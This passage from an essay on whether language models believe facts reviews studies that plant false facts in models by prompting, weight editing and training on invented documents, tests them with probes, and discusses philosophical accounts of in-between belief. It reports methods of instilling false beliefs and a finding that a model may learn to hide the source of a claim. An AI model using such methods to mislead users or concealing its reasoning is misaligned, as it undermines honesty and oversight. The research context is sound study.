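They used 24 false facts of four grades of plausibility, and usually planted one at a time in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The most plausible concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. The next grade was false versions of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson refusing to move to the LIV tour in 2022. "Subtle" falsehoods sounded technical, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. "Egregious" ones contradicted basic knowledge,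 such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law. Each fact came with a story of several paragraphs about a world in which it was true.

Slocum and colleagues planted the facts in three ways. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive versions of the instructions that precede a conversation, and kept the version that worked best. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the weights linking a subject to what the model says about it, so that the model gives, for example, 450°F instead of 350°F as the usual temperature for baking a cake. For training, they used 40,000 invented documents, including news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't bring up the fact all the time.

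Their first group of tests measured generality, which is close to what this report calls use. The researchers asked a model with the false baking temperature to write code for a smart oven. They also asked it about safety rules in commercial bakeries, which depend on how hot the ovens get. Another question asked for a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one better, and skipped responses that fitted neither clearly.

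Prompting and training on documents both passed these tests for most facts, though they did much worse on practical tasks when the fact was egregiously false. Direct editing failed the tests. One false story claimed that stock traders unconsciously set their prices according to Fibonacci ratios, and credited the discovery to an invented researcher. When asked whether finance students should take psychology courses, the prompted model and the one trained on documents recommended the courses and cited the invented research. The edited model weighed both sides without mentioning the research.

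The second group of tests measured robustness. The researchers told the model that it had recently learned something false and asked it to "answer according to what you actually believe". They also showed it a passage containing the planted fact and asked what was wrong with the passage, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. When the false fact had been supplied in a prompt, the model often abandoned it. One false fact was that Kansas voters had passed an amendment in August 2022, by 52 to 48 per cent, to remove abortion protections from the state constitution. Voters had actually rejected the amendment. When asked what it actually believed, the prompted model said that the amendment had been defeated, while the model trained on documents still said that it had passed.

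Facts from documents also survived longer reasoning. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before it answers, the researchers encouraged the model to look for contradictions in its knowledge. It switched from the false claim to the true one, or the reverse, during its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. But this is only modest evidence of conviction, because a model may have little practice at questioning what it has learned.

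In the third group of tests, Slocum and colleagues examined activations. They trained ordinary truth probes on general knowledge and applied them to the planted facts. When a false fact had been planted by prompting or by training on documents, the probes mostly classified it as true and the real fact as false, except when the false fact was egregious. For a stricter test, the researchers planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained probes specifically to distinguish false statements from true ones, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. These probes caught most of the planted falsehoods. They missed only facts planted through documents, namely all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

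| Test | Prompting | Direct editing | Training on documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related tasks, consequences and estimates | Mostly uses the false fact | Mostly doesn't use it | Mostly uses it |
| Questions that challenge the fact | Often drops it | Fails | Mostly keeps it, unless it is egregious |
| Ordinary truth probe | Mostly reads it as true | Poor | Mostly reads it as true |
| Probe trained to tell planted falsehoods from truths | Detects it | Detects it | Misses the most plausible facts |

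A probe that detects a planted fact doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The researchers found that one of the stricter probes partly tracked how normal a text was. The invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have been responding to those. The behavioural tests are better evidence of whether the model believes the fact.

### Facts that stay where someone put them

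The edited models give the strongest support for denying that the model believes the story. The editing often planted one aspect of a story without the rest, and the models then reasoned as though the story were false. They failed more completely than the edited GPT-J model, which at least sent people to Rome to see the Eiffel Tower. If a model repeats one sentence about the Fibonacci ratios but never uses it when giving trading advice, it seems right to say that the model doesn't believe the story.

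This doesn't show that direct editing can only produce recitation. AlphaEdit works on short links between a subject and an object, so Slocum and colleagues had to break each story into single sentences to use it. They found it hard to include enough context for the sentences to fit together without making them too long for the method. An edited model might hold one small fact quite well but lack the story that would make the fact useful. The original fact was also still in the model, so the model's failure to use the false one may show only that the original had a stronger effect on its answers.

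A comparison within the third method is cleaner. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training documents at 40,000 but varied how diverse they were. At one extreme, all the documents paraphrased a single text. Models trained on these did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but were much worse at using the fact in related tasks. Testing models only with direct questions can therefore miss large differences in how they use a fact.

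Models trained on varied English documents also gave the false answers when the researchers asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Recitation doesn't explain this well, because the models had not seen the invented facts in those languages. Recitation also wouldn't explain the travel assistant's answers if it could give the closing day in any language and however the user phrased the question. But translating a fact is a fairly small step from stating it, and doesn't have to involve drawing any conclusions from the fact.

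### Using a claim without believing it

Prompted facts raise a different problem, because the models used them but gave them up when challenged. This behaviour fits the philosopher Michael Bratman's notion of acceptance well. To accept P, in his sense, is to take P for granted when deciding what to do in a particular context. A builder may plan on the assumption that a project will cost as much as the highest estimate, because running out of money would be a disaster, even though she would bet on a lower figure. Someone may think a chair and a tall ladder equally likely to be sound, yet check only the ladder before using it.

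Bratman says that belief, unlike acceptance, depends on evidence rather than convenience, and that we can't normally change it at will. Belief also stays much the same from one context to the next, while acceptance can vary with the stakes. The builder constantly uses her high estimate when she hires workers and orders materials, but she doesn't believe it. So using a claim in many tasks isn't sufficient for believing it if all the tasks belong to the same project.

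In the Kansas case, the prompted model behaved much like the builder. It reported the amendment's defeat as soon as the researchers asked for its real view, and when they asked what was wrong with a passage claiming that the amendment had passed, it added that 59 per cent of voters had rejected it. Nobody had told it this during the conversation, so the true result had been available to it all along and it had set that result aside. Even if the model was simply following a new instruction, as it had followed the first, a system that can drop a claim on request, with no new evidence, seems to have accepted the claim rather than believed it.

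Slocum and colleagues also tested a model that they had told to pretend that a false fact was true. It passed many of the ordinary tests. But when the researchers described situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm, it gave the false answer much less often than a model trained on documents, at least for the subtle falsehoods and those about events before the end of the training data. One would expect this difference if the model told to pretend was only accepting the claim and the model trained on documents had come closer to believing it.

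Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, examined whether models attribute prompted facts to the prompt. In one of their examples, the prompt tells Qwen3-8B, a small model, that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The user then asks for an itinerary in Canada's capital that takes the altitude into account. The ordinary model acted on facts given in this way in 30 per cent of its responses, but only 8 per cent of all responses did so without mentioning the prompt as the source. Attributing a claim to the prompt, as in "according to your note, the capital is in the Himalayas", does not commit the model to much.

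Their reading of the model's activations also suggests acceptance. They used a method that translates activations from partway through the network into words, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up. These words came up more when the ordinary model had a false fact in its prompt. Slocum and colleagues' ordinary truth probes, however, classified prompted facts as true. The studies used different models and methods, and Slocum and colleagues had selected an especially persuasive prompt, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But they show that a single reading of a model's activations is weak evidence about whether it believes a prompted claim.

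Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on documents about thousands of false facts. They placed the relevant fact before each document so that the model would learn to treat whatever appeared there as something it knew. On simple questions about new facts, the trained model followed the fact without mentioning the source 86 per cent of the time, up from 9 per cent. It still gave way under pressure more often than models trained on documents about one particular fact. It gave way less often after further training that rewarded it for not mentioning the prompt, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that it may have learned to hide the source without believing the fact any more firmly.

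The inverse-cube example from Slocum and colleagues is harder to classify. Under Newton's law, doubling the distance between two bodies reduces the gravitational force to a quarter, while under an inverse-cube law it reduces the force to an eighth. A model trained on documents about the false law used it to solve physics problems. The training even affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Yet when the researchers showed the model a text that stated the inverse-cube law and asked what was wrong with the text, it could identify the law as false.

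This is the museum case in reverse, since the model used the claim and then denied it. The question presupposed that something in the text was false, and the inverse-cube law was an obvious candidate because it conflicts with so much else in physics. But models usually failed to identify more plausible planted falsehoods when researchers asked them the same question. The inverse-cube law probably never displaced what the model had already learned about gravity, and the model relied on each in different circumstances. It seems wrong to say that the model believed the inverse-cube law, even though it used the law in its calculations.

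These experiments also bear on Shanahan's demand that a believer respond to evidence. When Slocum and colleagues gave a document-trained model web search results that contradicted its planted fact, it often switched to the truth. The original model was about as likely to switch to the falsehood when search results supported it. Models evidently respond to what they read, which counts against the view that they only recite fixed answers. But these models didn't distinguish good evidence from bad very well, so they fell short of the ability Shanahan had in mind.

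### Beliefs that nobody taught a model to state

In the museum case, the assistant states a fact without using it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tried to produce a belief without training models to state it. They relied on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a few core beliefs about oneself shape how a person reacts to, explains and copes with events. Someone who believes she is incapable might blame herself for a late bus and give up on the day's plans.

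The researchers took everyday situations and had a language model write a brief reaction to each from six points of view: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, and incapable and capable. They trained ten models, ranging from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on about 340 reactions from one point of view at a time. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2 per cent of the reactions.

Wu and colleagues tested what the models had learned with a questionnaire. Each situation came with six possible replies, one for each belief, and they recorded which reply the model gave the highest probability. They focused on kinds of question that were not in the training, such as why something had happened or what the speaker remembered about it. The share of replies that matched the trained belief rose from 16.7 per cent to between 31 and 41 per cent. Training on neutral reactions to the same events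 didn't have this effect.

Two of the pairs also affected how models behaved in unrelated tasks. Models trained on reactions from the "worthless" point of view were less likely to state a need of their own than models trained on the "worthy" one. The "incapable" models answered "I don't know" to factual questions more often than the "capable" models, but got about as many right when that option wasn't available. On questions that both versions could answer correctly, the "incapable" ones chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. So a model can also fail to state something it would otherwise get right, which means the absence of a statement is no better proof that a belief is missing than the absence of use.

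The third pair, unlovable and lovable, had no clear effect of its own on behaviour. The training may still have taught these models a belief and not just a style of reply, since the "unlovable" models expected slightly worse treatment from other people than models with the other negative beliefs did. That belief may differ from the one on the label. The "unlovable" models' questionnaire replies moved further towards "worthless" than towards "unlovable", and clinicians who sorted the replies without knowing the key confused those two most often among the negative beliefs. The researchers' tasks may also have given a belief about being lovable few chances to affect behaviour, since it would matter most in close relationships.

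There are also reasons to doubt the other pairs. When Wu and colleagues corrected for how probable each reply was without its situation, the shift in one model fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. Much of the effect in that model may therefore have been a tendency to favour certain sentences, whatever the question. They also didn't test how the models responded to evidence against the beliefs, the test that the prompted facts failed. Wu and colleagues use "belief" only for a pattern of responses that behaves as Beck's theory predicts. The "I don't know" results make this use reasonable for the competence pair, but not for the connection pair.

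### From "not used here" to "not believed"

A rough calculation shows how little a single failure proves. Suppose the assistant's reply about Tuesdays makes us 90 per cent confident that it has the belief, which is odds of 9 to 1. Suppose too that a believer would overlook the closing day and choose Tuesday in one plan out of ten, while an assistant without the belief would choose it in one plan out of three. After one Tuesday plan, the odds are

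9 × (0.1 / 0.333) = 2.7

or 2.7 to 1, which still leaves us 73 per cent confident that the assistant has the belief. A second, independent failure would bring this down to about 45 per cent.

But further failures of the same kind are rarely independent. If something about three-day itineraries makes the assistant overlook opening hours, we learn little about other tasks from a hundred such failures. Failures in different tasks are stronger evidence that the assistant lacks the belief. We could ask it to check a friend's plan to meet at the museum on Tuesday, or to estimate the museum's weekly visitors from the number on a typical day. We could also mention a power cut that affected the city only on Tuesday and ask whether the museum had to send visitors home. An assistant that believes the museum is closed on Tuesdays should get at least some of these right without a reminder.

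The assistant must also be able to do the tasks. If it avoids sending visitors to a second museum on that museum's closing day, in the same kinds of task, a general weakness at planning can't explain its mistakes with the first. But if it ignores every museum's closing days, the failures are better evidence about its planning than about its beliefs about the first museum. Its aims and instructions matter too, because a user who tells it to assume that every museum is open has given it a reason to ignore the fact.

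We can say that an assistant does not believe a fact when it states the fact if asked directly, but the fact makes almost no difference to several kinds of task in which it does use similar facts, and nothing has given it a reason to ignore this one. If it uses the closing day reliably in some of those tasks and never in others, the information may be available for only part of what it does, and saying flatly that it lacks the belief would be too strong. Slocum and colleagues' edited models come close to meeting this standard for denial. The museum assistant does not, because the only evidence against it is one bad plan. The models that learned a fact from paraphrases of a single text are harder to judge. They answered direct questions well but used the fact in other tasks less often than models that had learned it from varied documents.

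## The second answer: the model partly believes it

Suppose we test thirty times whether the travel assistant believes the museum is closed on Tuesdays. In ten tests we ask directly whether the museum is open on Tuesdays, and it says no every time. In another ten we ask open questions that it can answer correctly only by relying on the Tuesday closing, such as how many days next month a visitor could get in, and it gets seven right. In the last ten we ask it to plan a trip where everything except the closing favours visiting on Tuesday, and it avoids Tuesday only twice.

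The fact that the museum is closed on Tuesdays affects most of this assistant's inferences, so it would be wrong to say flatly that the assistant doesn't believe it. But a traveller who was told that the assistant does believe it would trust its plans too much. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks a careful speaker should neither attribute nor deny the belief in such cases.

### Matching part of a pattern

On Schwitzgebel's account, each belief has a dispositional stereotype, which is the cluster of dispositions we associate with it. He compares this with our stereotype of a tiger, which has four legs and stripes. A three-legged white tiger is still a tiger, but not a stereotypical one. Someone with every disposition in the cluster has the belief, and someone with none of them lacks it. In between, attributing the belief becomes more appropriate as the person has more of the dispositions, and more of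 the central ones.

Which dispositions matter most depends on why we are asking. Suppose a child reads and remembers that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. If we want to know how she'll do in a quiz on dates, we can say she believes it. But she won't conclude that Europeans landed there in 1620, so saying she believes it would be misleading in a discussion of colonial history.

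Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* gives the best-known example. Juliet, a white philosophy professor, has studied the evidence and concluded that all races are equally intelligent. She argues for this sincerely and well, and blatantly racist remarks shock her. Yet when she looks at a new class, the black students never seem bright to her. An insightful comment from one of them surprises her more than it would from a white or Asian student, and this bias affects her grading. She may know all this about herself and try to correct it.

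Schwitzgebel holds that it is not quite right to say either that Juliet believes the races are equally intelligent or that she doesn't. Someone predicting which side she will take in a debate can simply say that she believes it, while a black student advising another about Juliet's class can fairly say that she doesn't. Neither answer describes her fully, just as "honest" doesn't fully describe a person who is scrupulous about everything except her love life.

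Juliet's conclusion is a judgement, which she makes at particular moments. Schwitzgebel distinguishes this from her standing belief, which she has or lacks even while asleep. A judgement often changes a person's other dispositions at once, but it can be sincere and free of doubt without doing so. When someone tells Schwitzgebel that John has replaced Georgia as head of department, he is immediately ready to take his questions to John and put his forms in John's box. But he has also caught himself heading for the office to find Georgia.

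On this distinction, the assistant's ten correct replies are at most ten judgements on the same question. Chalmers would locate such judgements in the activations, and any standing belief in the weights. To find out whether the assistant has the standing belief, we have to see what it does when nobody asks about Tuesdays.

A milder example of Schwitzgebel's is closer to the museum case. Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, and realises that he needs another route. But he drives towards the bridge on each of the next two mornings. He also asks his wife to collect the dry cleaning, forgetting that his new route goes past the cleaner's. She might well tell him that he *knows* the bridge is closed. Schwitzgebel agrees that Ben knows it, but thinks he is in between believing it and not believing it, because Schwitzgebel takes knowledge to be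 a capacity and belief a tendency. Most epistemologists would object that nobody can know something without believing it. But if Schwitzgebel is right, we can say that the assistant knows when the museum is closed and still hesitate to say that it believes it.

### Why the profile is not a degree of belief of 0.63

The assistant got the closing day right in 19 of the 30 tests, a rate of about 0.63. An assistant that believed to degree 0.63 that the museum is closed on Tuesdays would behave quite differently, so this rate is not its degree of belief.

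Suppose that a successful visit is worth 10 points to the traveller and the convenience of going on Tuesday is worth 1 point, and that the museum is certain to be open on the other days. If *p* is the probability that it is closed on Tuesdays, the expected value of a Tuesday visit is

10(1 − *p*) + 1

while a visit on another day is worth 10. Tuesday is better only if *p* is below 0.1. At 0.63 it is worth 4.7 points, less than half as much as another day. A planner with that degree of belief would avoid Tuesday every time, though it would hedge when asked directly.

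| Test | The assistant | A planner that thinks the closing 63 per cent likely |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Says "closed" 10 times out of 10 | Says "probably closed, but check" |
| Inference | Relies on the closing 7 times out of 10 | Gives a qualified answer, such as "probably six days a week" |
| Plan | Avoids Tuesday 2 times out of 10 | Avoids Tuesday 10 times out of 10 |

No other degree of belief fits better, because the confident replies suggest one near 1, while the eight Tuesday plans make sense only if it is below 0.1.

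The average also depends on how many tests of each kind we run. If we had asked 100 direct questions instead of ten and the assistant had answered them all correctly, the average would have been 109 out of 120, or 0.91, even though the assistant was the same. A second assistant that scored 6, 6 and 7 would have the same average as the first, but a traveller should trust its plans more and its answers less. Schwitzgebel makes the same general point about people. Their dispositions can match a belief in some respects and not in others, so a single number often can't describe the match.

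A system can therefore be in between believing and not believing something without being uncertain about it. Schwitzgebel's example is Ellen, who studied Spanish at school and readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. When she talks about a male anarchist, though, she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine. She feels confident both when she states the rule and when she breaks it, so it would be wrong to describe her as 60 per cent sure of it. Similarly, the assistant might say in one conversation that the museum is closed on Tuesdays and write in another "start Tuesday at the museum, which opens at ten", without expressing doubt in either.

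A third assistant has found two websites with conflicting opening hours and thinks it 63 per cent likely that the museum is closed on Tuesday. It says that the museum is probably closed, schedules the visit for Sunday, and suggests phoning ahead if the user is free only on Tuesday. Schwitzgebel counts low confidence as one way of falling short of the plain belief that the museum is closed. But this assistant believes outright that the museum is *probably* closed, and we can use its 63 per cent confidence to predict what it will do in every kind of task.

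Smolin and Wilder's strongest models resembled this third assistant, since one number for each patient predicted both the models' reports and their decisions. If the models had been confident in their reports but indifferent to the disease in their decisions, no single number would have predicted both. But unlike the museum assistant, the models had the relevant details in every prompt.

### What carries over from people to models

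Schwitzgebel's cluster for a human belief contains behavioural dispositions, cognitive dispositions, and phenomenal dispositions, which are dispositions to have conscious experiences. Someone who believes that the museum is closed on Tuesdays would feel surprised to find it open, and might silently say "it's closed today" to herself as she walked past. We can't assume that a language model has such experiences. If it writes "I'm surprised to hear that", it shows a behavioural disposition, which training on human text could produce whether or not the model feels anything.

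Without these feelings, the human examples lose much of their force. Another of Schwitzgebel's characters, Kaipeng, sincerely agrees with the Stoics that death is not bad, but he trembles on the battlefield and regrets the deaths of good people for their own sake. Without his conviction and fear, he would only recite arguments and take steps to stay alive, which would still be a conflict, but a weaker one. We also have less reason to treat the assistant's replies as we treat Juliet's avowals, which impress us partly because she feels convinced.

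Schwitzgebel holds that a system without consciousness is at best an in-between believer. This doesn't help with the museum case, because it applies equally to a model's belief that Paris is the capital of France. The second answer is therefore more informative as a claim about belief\*, which leaves consciousness out. The model would match nearly all of the pattern for believing\* that Paris is the capital, but only part of the pattern for believing\* that the museum is closed on Tuesdays.

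For a model, the remaining evidence is what it says, denies, concludes, plans and does with its tools, and how stable all this is across conversations. Next-token probabilities also provide a measurable stand-in for surprise. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by −log₂ of its probability. If the model gives "closed" a probability of 1/2 after "On Tuesday the museum was", and "crowded" a probability of 1/64, then "closed" scores 1 bit and "crowded" scores 6. This would be some evidence that the model expects the museum to be closed, though it may just be that people write "closed" more often in such sentences.

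Excuses also carry over to models, within limits. If a user insists on Tuesday, a Tuesday plan doesn't count against the belief. As a rough rule, Schwitzgebel suggests rejecting an excuse if accepting it would make the attribution useless. By that rule, writing an itinerary doesn't excuse a travel assistant for ignoring the closing day, since people use the assistant to write itineraries.

### Alief, avowal and action

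Philosophers have proposed several definite answers about Juliet. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler 2007) starts from milder cases, such as the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the rim, 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Visitors wouldn't step onto it unless they believed it was safe, yet some cling to the side. Gendler attributes this to an *alief*, a state that links a representation, a feeling and a pattern of behaviour by association. Something in the surroundings or the mind triggers the alief, and here the sight of the drop triggers fear and an urge to retreat.

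She also tells of a time when she left her wallet at home and borrowed cash from a friend. While thanking him because she didn't have her wallet, she searched her bag for the wallet to put the cash in. She hadn't forgotten where it was, and she wasn't searching in case it was in the bag after all.

This sounds much like an assistant that mentions the closing day and then schedules a Tuesday visit. A request for a three-day trip might prompt the model to list the sights in a familiar order, much as the cash prompted a search for the wallet. We have no good reason to attribute to a model the feeling that Gendler includes in alief, but it could have the other two parts.

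The assistant's scores fit alief badly, though. In Gendler's cases, what people say, what they would bet on, what they infer and how they behave overall all point to the same belief. The assistant draws the right inference only seven times out of ten, and most of its plans fit the opposite belief. Gendler denies that her own cases are in-between beliefs. Schwitzgebel agrees about people who tremble on a glass floor, because their reaction is narrow and arguably excused. Alief would better describe an assistant that scored 10, 10 and 9, and slipped only when a request resembled a popular itinerary. Even then, it might be unnecessary, since Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires fully explain many of Gendler's cases. The assistant's slip might similarly come from an aim, such as writing an itinerary that reads smoothly.

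Gendler and the philosopher Aaron Zimmerman extend this approach to people like Juliet. On their view, she believes what she avows, and her racist reactions come from something other than belief. They argue that beliefs, unlike habits, respond to evidence and argument. Schwitzgebel thinks this exaggerates the difference. When he starts parking in a new place, he soon walks the right way without thinking. He also suspects that many liberals would be slow to give up their avowed view of race and intelligence if good evidence against it appeared.

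In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne argues against the view that people believe what they say, but describes another reason for its appeal. Beliefs seem to be intelligent states, and one might think that only states involved in speech and conscious thought are sophisticated enough to be beliefs. For a language model, this is no reason to favor the reply over the plan, because both are language. Writing a good itinerary also takes more intelligence than answering "closed".

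The point about evidence applies to models, but it can mislead. If new training on the museum's hours changed the assistant's answers but not its plans, that wouldn't necessarily mean the answers express its beliefs because they respond to evidence. Slocum and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained on paraphrases of a single text, and it is more likely to occur because direct answers are easier to change than because they are more rational.

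Schwitzgebel also objects on practical grounds that counting sincere judgements as beliefs makes it too easy for people to think themselves free of racism once they have reached the right conclusion. Developers who equated a model's beliefs with its answers could become complacent in the same way, and stop retraining the museum assistant once it gave the new closing day.

David Hunter takes the opposite view of at least some such cases, and holds that people can believe things they themselves judge to be false. On this view, Juliet believes that black people are less intelligent. If Schwitzgebel had to choose, he would lean towards this answer, because it better captures her daily behaviour. But he rejects it because it leaves out how she reasons when she reflects and which side she would take in an argument.

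Hunter's view is less convincing when applied to the assistant. It would mean that the assistant believes the museum is *open* on Tuesdays, but an assistant that ignored closing days would have produced the same eight plans. A warning to expect long queues at the museum on Tuesday would be better evidence of that belief. It is also hard to see how an assistant that believed the museum was open could draw the right conclusion seven times out of ten. Juliet's reactions, by contrast, are consistently biased in one direction.

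Darrell Rowbottom suggests a third possibility, that an in-between believer like Juliet may have a degree of belief that is highly sensitive to context. She would then be confident of racial equality in a debate and much less confident in front of her class. Schwitzgebel objects by asking what she believes while mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. This objection is weaker for models if Chalmers is right that each conversation has its own quasi-agent, because no quasi-agent would then have to hold a belief between conversations.

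But Schwitzgebel also points out that Juliet could undervalue a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion. A model could similarly note in an itinerary that the museum is closed on Tuesdays and still schedule a visit for Tuesday. A change of context can't explain this, unless the context changes from one line to the next.

Brie Gertler seems to say that people like Juliet hold both beliefs. Schwitzgebel finds this as confusing as calling a computer both reliable and unreliable, though it would make more sense if the two beliefs were stored in separate places. In *Alief or belief?*, Albahari (2013) proposes a contextual approach to the dispute. This approach suits the assistant fairly well, since someone who only wants the opening hours can say that the assistant believes the museum is closed, but someone who wants an itinerary should not say this.

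### Whether "in between" explains anything

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think cases like Juliet's and Ben's seem to lack a definite answer only because the descriptions leave too much out. If we knew which representations a person had stored, and which mental processes could use them, we could say what the person believed and why they behaved as they did. They would object that calling the assistant "in between" merely repeats the test results without explaining why a system that can answer the question ten times out of ten fails to plan around the answer.

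In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) also reject Schwitzgebel's attempt to revive dispositionalism, including his claim that it has an advantage in handling in-between cases. But the second answer doesn't depend on dispositionalism. As Schwitzgebel points out, a representationalist can accept in-between cases too, because a stored representation can play only part of a belief's role.

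His best reply to the charge of emptiness is that the detailed profile predicts behaviour, even if the label "in between" doesn't. One can check this with the invented scores. Suppose we predict how likely the assistant is to get the closing day right in each new test, and measure the error by squaring the difference between our prediction and the result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If its success rates stay the same, predicting 1 for direct questions, 0.7 for inferences and 0.2 for plans gives an average error of

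(0 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.12

Predicting 0.63 for every test gives an error of 0.23. Assuming the assistant fully believes the claim, and so always succeeds, gives an error of 0.37. Assuming it can only recite the claim, and so gives correct replies but makes no correct inferences or plans, gives an error of 0.30.

It is less clear what the profile predicts about new kinds of task. If a user asks the assistant to check a friend's itinerary, it might do as well as it does on inferences or as badly as it does on plans. Schwitzgebel offers some help, because he thinks people tend to depart from the stereotypes in recognisable ways. Ellen hasn't noticed that "anarquista" conflicts with her rule, and would probably give up the rule if somebody reminded her of the word. A person who has half forgotten a phone number may need to see the number itself before recognising it. If the assistant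 is like Ellen, asking it to check its plan should help even if nobody mentions Tuesdays. If it is more like the person with the phone number, it may need to be told the closing day again.

Schwitzgebel holds that people's dispositions settle what they believe, but he still thinks it is worth asking why they have those dispositions. Suppose two assistants score 10, 7 and 2. One can't retrieve the closing day while planning, and the other retrieves it but follows a habitual itinerary anyway. If they respond differently to reminders, their dispositions differ, and thirty tests were too few to show it. If they behave alike whatever anyone asks them, Schwitzgebel would say they believe the same thing to the same extent, even though developers would have to fix them differently. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would say their beliefs might differ.

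## Beliefs available for some tasks and not for others

In the thirty tests, the travel assistant got the museum's closing day right in all ten direct answers, seven of the ten inferences and two of the ten plans. The seven correct inferences all answered questions about when visitors could get in. The three wrong ones answered questions that didn't mention opening times, such as whether a Tuesday street market would take trade from the museum's café. The two correct plans were the only ones for which the user had asked to see opening times beside each stop.

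Philosophers call this pattern fragmentation. The assistant holds the information about the Tuesday closing, but only some requests make it available. It does as well as any believer on one kind of request and as badly as a system without that information on another. In-between belief is different because its failures can be spread across requests in any way.

### From Lewis to access tables

The philosopher David Lewis described a divided mind of this sort in 1982. In an example that *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) adapts from his, Andy treats Charing Cross Road as running east to west when he walks to Leicester Square, but as running north to south when he goes by train. Stalnaker developed the idea in 1984. He held that a person can be in several belief states at once and believes whatever at least one of them entails. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*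 explains that he thought this was part of why people don't know everything that follows from their beliefs. Someone might believe P in one state and "if P then Q" in another, and never combine them to conclude Q.

In 2008 Andy Egan suggested that creatures like us may need fragmented beliefs. Our senses make us believe things immediately, although they aren't perfectly reliable. Keeping beliefs in separate compartments could stop one mistaken perception from upsetting everything else we believe.

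Elga and Rayo start with the reverse phone book, which hackers prized in the early 1980s. It had the same entries as an ordinary phone book but listed them by number, so a hacker with only a number could quickly find the name. Similarly, a person can remember something for one task but not for another. Jack can't say who lives in apartment 23-H, but when someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H.

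If we say Jack believes that Ogden lives in 23-H, we will expect him to answer both questions, and if we say he doesn't, we will expect him to answer neither. One could say he acquires the belief only when he hears Ogden's name, but then something already in his mind must explain why he answers so quickly.

Elga and Rayo therefore list the situations in which a person has to answer or choose, and write beside each one the information available to the person in that situation. They call this an access table. The entries can be degrees of belief, in which case a rational person chooses whatever has the highest expected value according to the entry for the current situation. With invented numbers, the assistant's table might look like this:

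| Situation | Degree of belief that the museum is closed on Tuesdays |
|---|---|
| The request names the museum and mentions opening times | 0.97 |
| The request doesn't mention opening times | 0.05, as for any attraction on any day |
| The request gives a day and asks which places are closed | Not yet tested |

In the earlier calculation, a successful visit was worth 10 points and the convenience of going on Tuesday was worth 1. With a degree of belief of 0.05, a Tuesday visit has an expected value of 10 × 0.95 + 1 = 10.5 points, which is more than the 10 points for another day. With a degree of belief of 0.97, it is worth only 1.3. The higher degree explains the confident replies and the lower one explains the eight Tuesday plans, but no single degree of belief could explain both.

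An access table doesn't describe the mechanism that makes the information available. Elga and Rayo imagine a bar full of alien species, where two drinkers with completely different brains could have the same access table. Two assistants that behave alike but go wrong for different reasons could also have the same access table.

### What fragmentation predicts

Elga and Rayo would say that the assistant believes the museum is closed on Tuesdays only if its access table predicts enough of the dispositions that people associate with that belief. They reject Stalnaker's principle, on which one belief state is enough for the assistant to have the belief. They take their test from Schwitzgebel and don't present their account as a rival to his. An assistant can therefore be both fragmented and in between believing and not believing.

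But the two descriptions lead to different expectations about new requests. From the scores alone, we would expect about two good plans in any new batch of ten, while from the table we would expect ten if the users ask for opening times and none if they don't, however often we repeat the test. Schwitzgebel could add this detail to his profile of the assistant, but in-between belief doesn't require success to depend on the kind of request. Ben, who kept driving towards the closed bridge, might remember the closure on the third morning even though nothing about the drive had changed.

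It also matters which information is available for which task. In another of Elga and Rayo's examples, a witness confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless face. A second witness does the opposite. Both are confused about whether the criminal had a beard, and one could say of either witness that they believe both that he did and that he didn't. The police can work out which witness will pick the bearded man only from a description that mentions the tasks.

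### Facts that models retrieve in one direction

Nobody has yet asked the assistant which places are closed on Tuesdays, but experiments with other models suggest it might leave out the museum. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". One of the invented facts used in training was that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey Through Time". A model that learns this from sentences beginning with her name may be unable to produce her name when asked who directed the film.

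*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the shorthand "B is A" can be misleading. A fair test must use the proper inverse of the relation. "The museum is a building" doesn't imply that any given building is the museum, so a model that doesn't reverse it has made no mistake.

Models still fail in this way after standard training on one direction of a fact, as they did in 2023. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry tested this in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), using four sets of invented facts. The simplest set had 1,000 entities and 20 relations, which gave 40,000 sentences counting both directions. The models were trained on all of them except the reversed versions of 200 facts. This gave them plenty of evidence that the relations could be reversed, yet after standard next-token training their accuracy on the missing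 sentences was close to zero.

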